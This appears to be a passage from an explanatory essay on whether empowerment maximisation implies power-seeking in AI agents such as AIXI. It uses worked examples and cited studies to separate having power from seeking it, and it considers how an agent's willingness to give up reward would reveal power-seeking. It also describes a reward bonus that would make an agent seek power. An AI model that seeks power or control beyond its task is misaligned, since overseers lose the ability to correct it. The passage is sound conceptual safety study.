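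The claim that power-seeking follows is therefore an interpretation that the equations don't support. Hayashi and Takahashi argue for it with the example of an agent that must choose between two regions with the same short-term reward, one with many options and one with few. An agent that values empowerment would by definition choose the region with many options, but neither AIXI nor the original Self-AIXI has been given that value. Hayashi and Takahashi describe their results as primarily conceptual.

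### Having power and seeking it

A designer could give an agent a motive to seek power directly, by adding a bonus of β per bit of empowerment to its reward. On the screen where freezing earns 3 and control earns at most 1, control would be better when 1 + 3β is greater than 3, so when β is above 2/3. The agent would then seek power because of the bonus, whatever its other goals.

Measuring an agent's empowerment doesn't reveal whether it has a motive to seek power, because the definition takes a maximum over all policies and so doesn't depend on the agent's own policy. An agent that is about to freeze the screen and one that would do anything to prevent it have the same empowerment at the start. Capdepuy called empowerment "a potential quantity" for this reason.

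Measuring the information that actually flows doesn't solve the problem. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, point out that someone who deterministically pursues a known goal generates no directed information. Maximizing directed information requires random actions, which a goal-directed agent usually has reason to avoid.

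High empowerment may not be useful. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a robot assists a person who has three steps to reach one of four goals. Under one policy, the robot blocks the way to every goal but lets the person flip any of seven irrelevant switches, or none, at each step. This gives the person 3 · log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. Under the other policy, the switches don't work but the person can reach any of the goals. They can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or none, which makes 13 possible outcomes and only log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this for a fully observable environment with finitely many states, but the same thing can happen with histories, since a state can record the path that led to it.

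Evidence of power-seeking has to come from what an agent gives up to gain or keep power. If an agent refuses a reward of 3 for freezing the screen and instead accepts a reward of 1 while keeping control of it, the agent gives up 2. It may do so to keep the 3 bits of control, but it could also just like to see the image change. One could tell these apart by offering it a screen that changes by itself.
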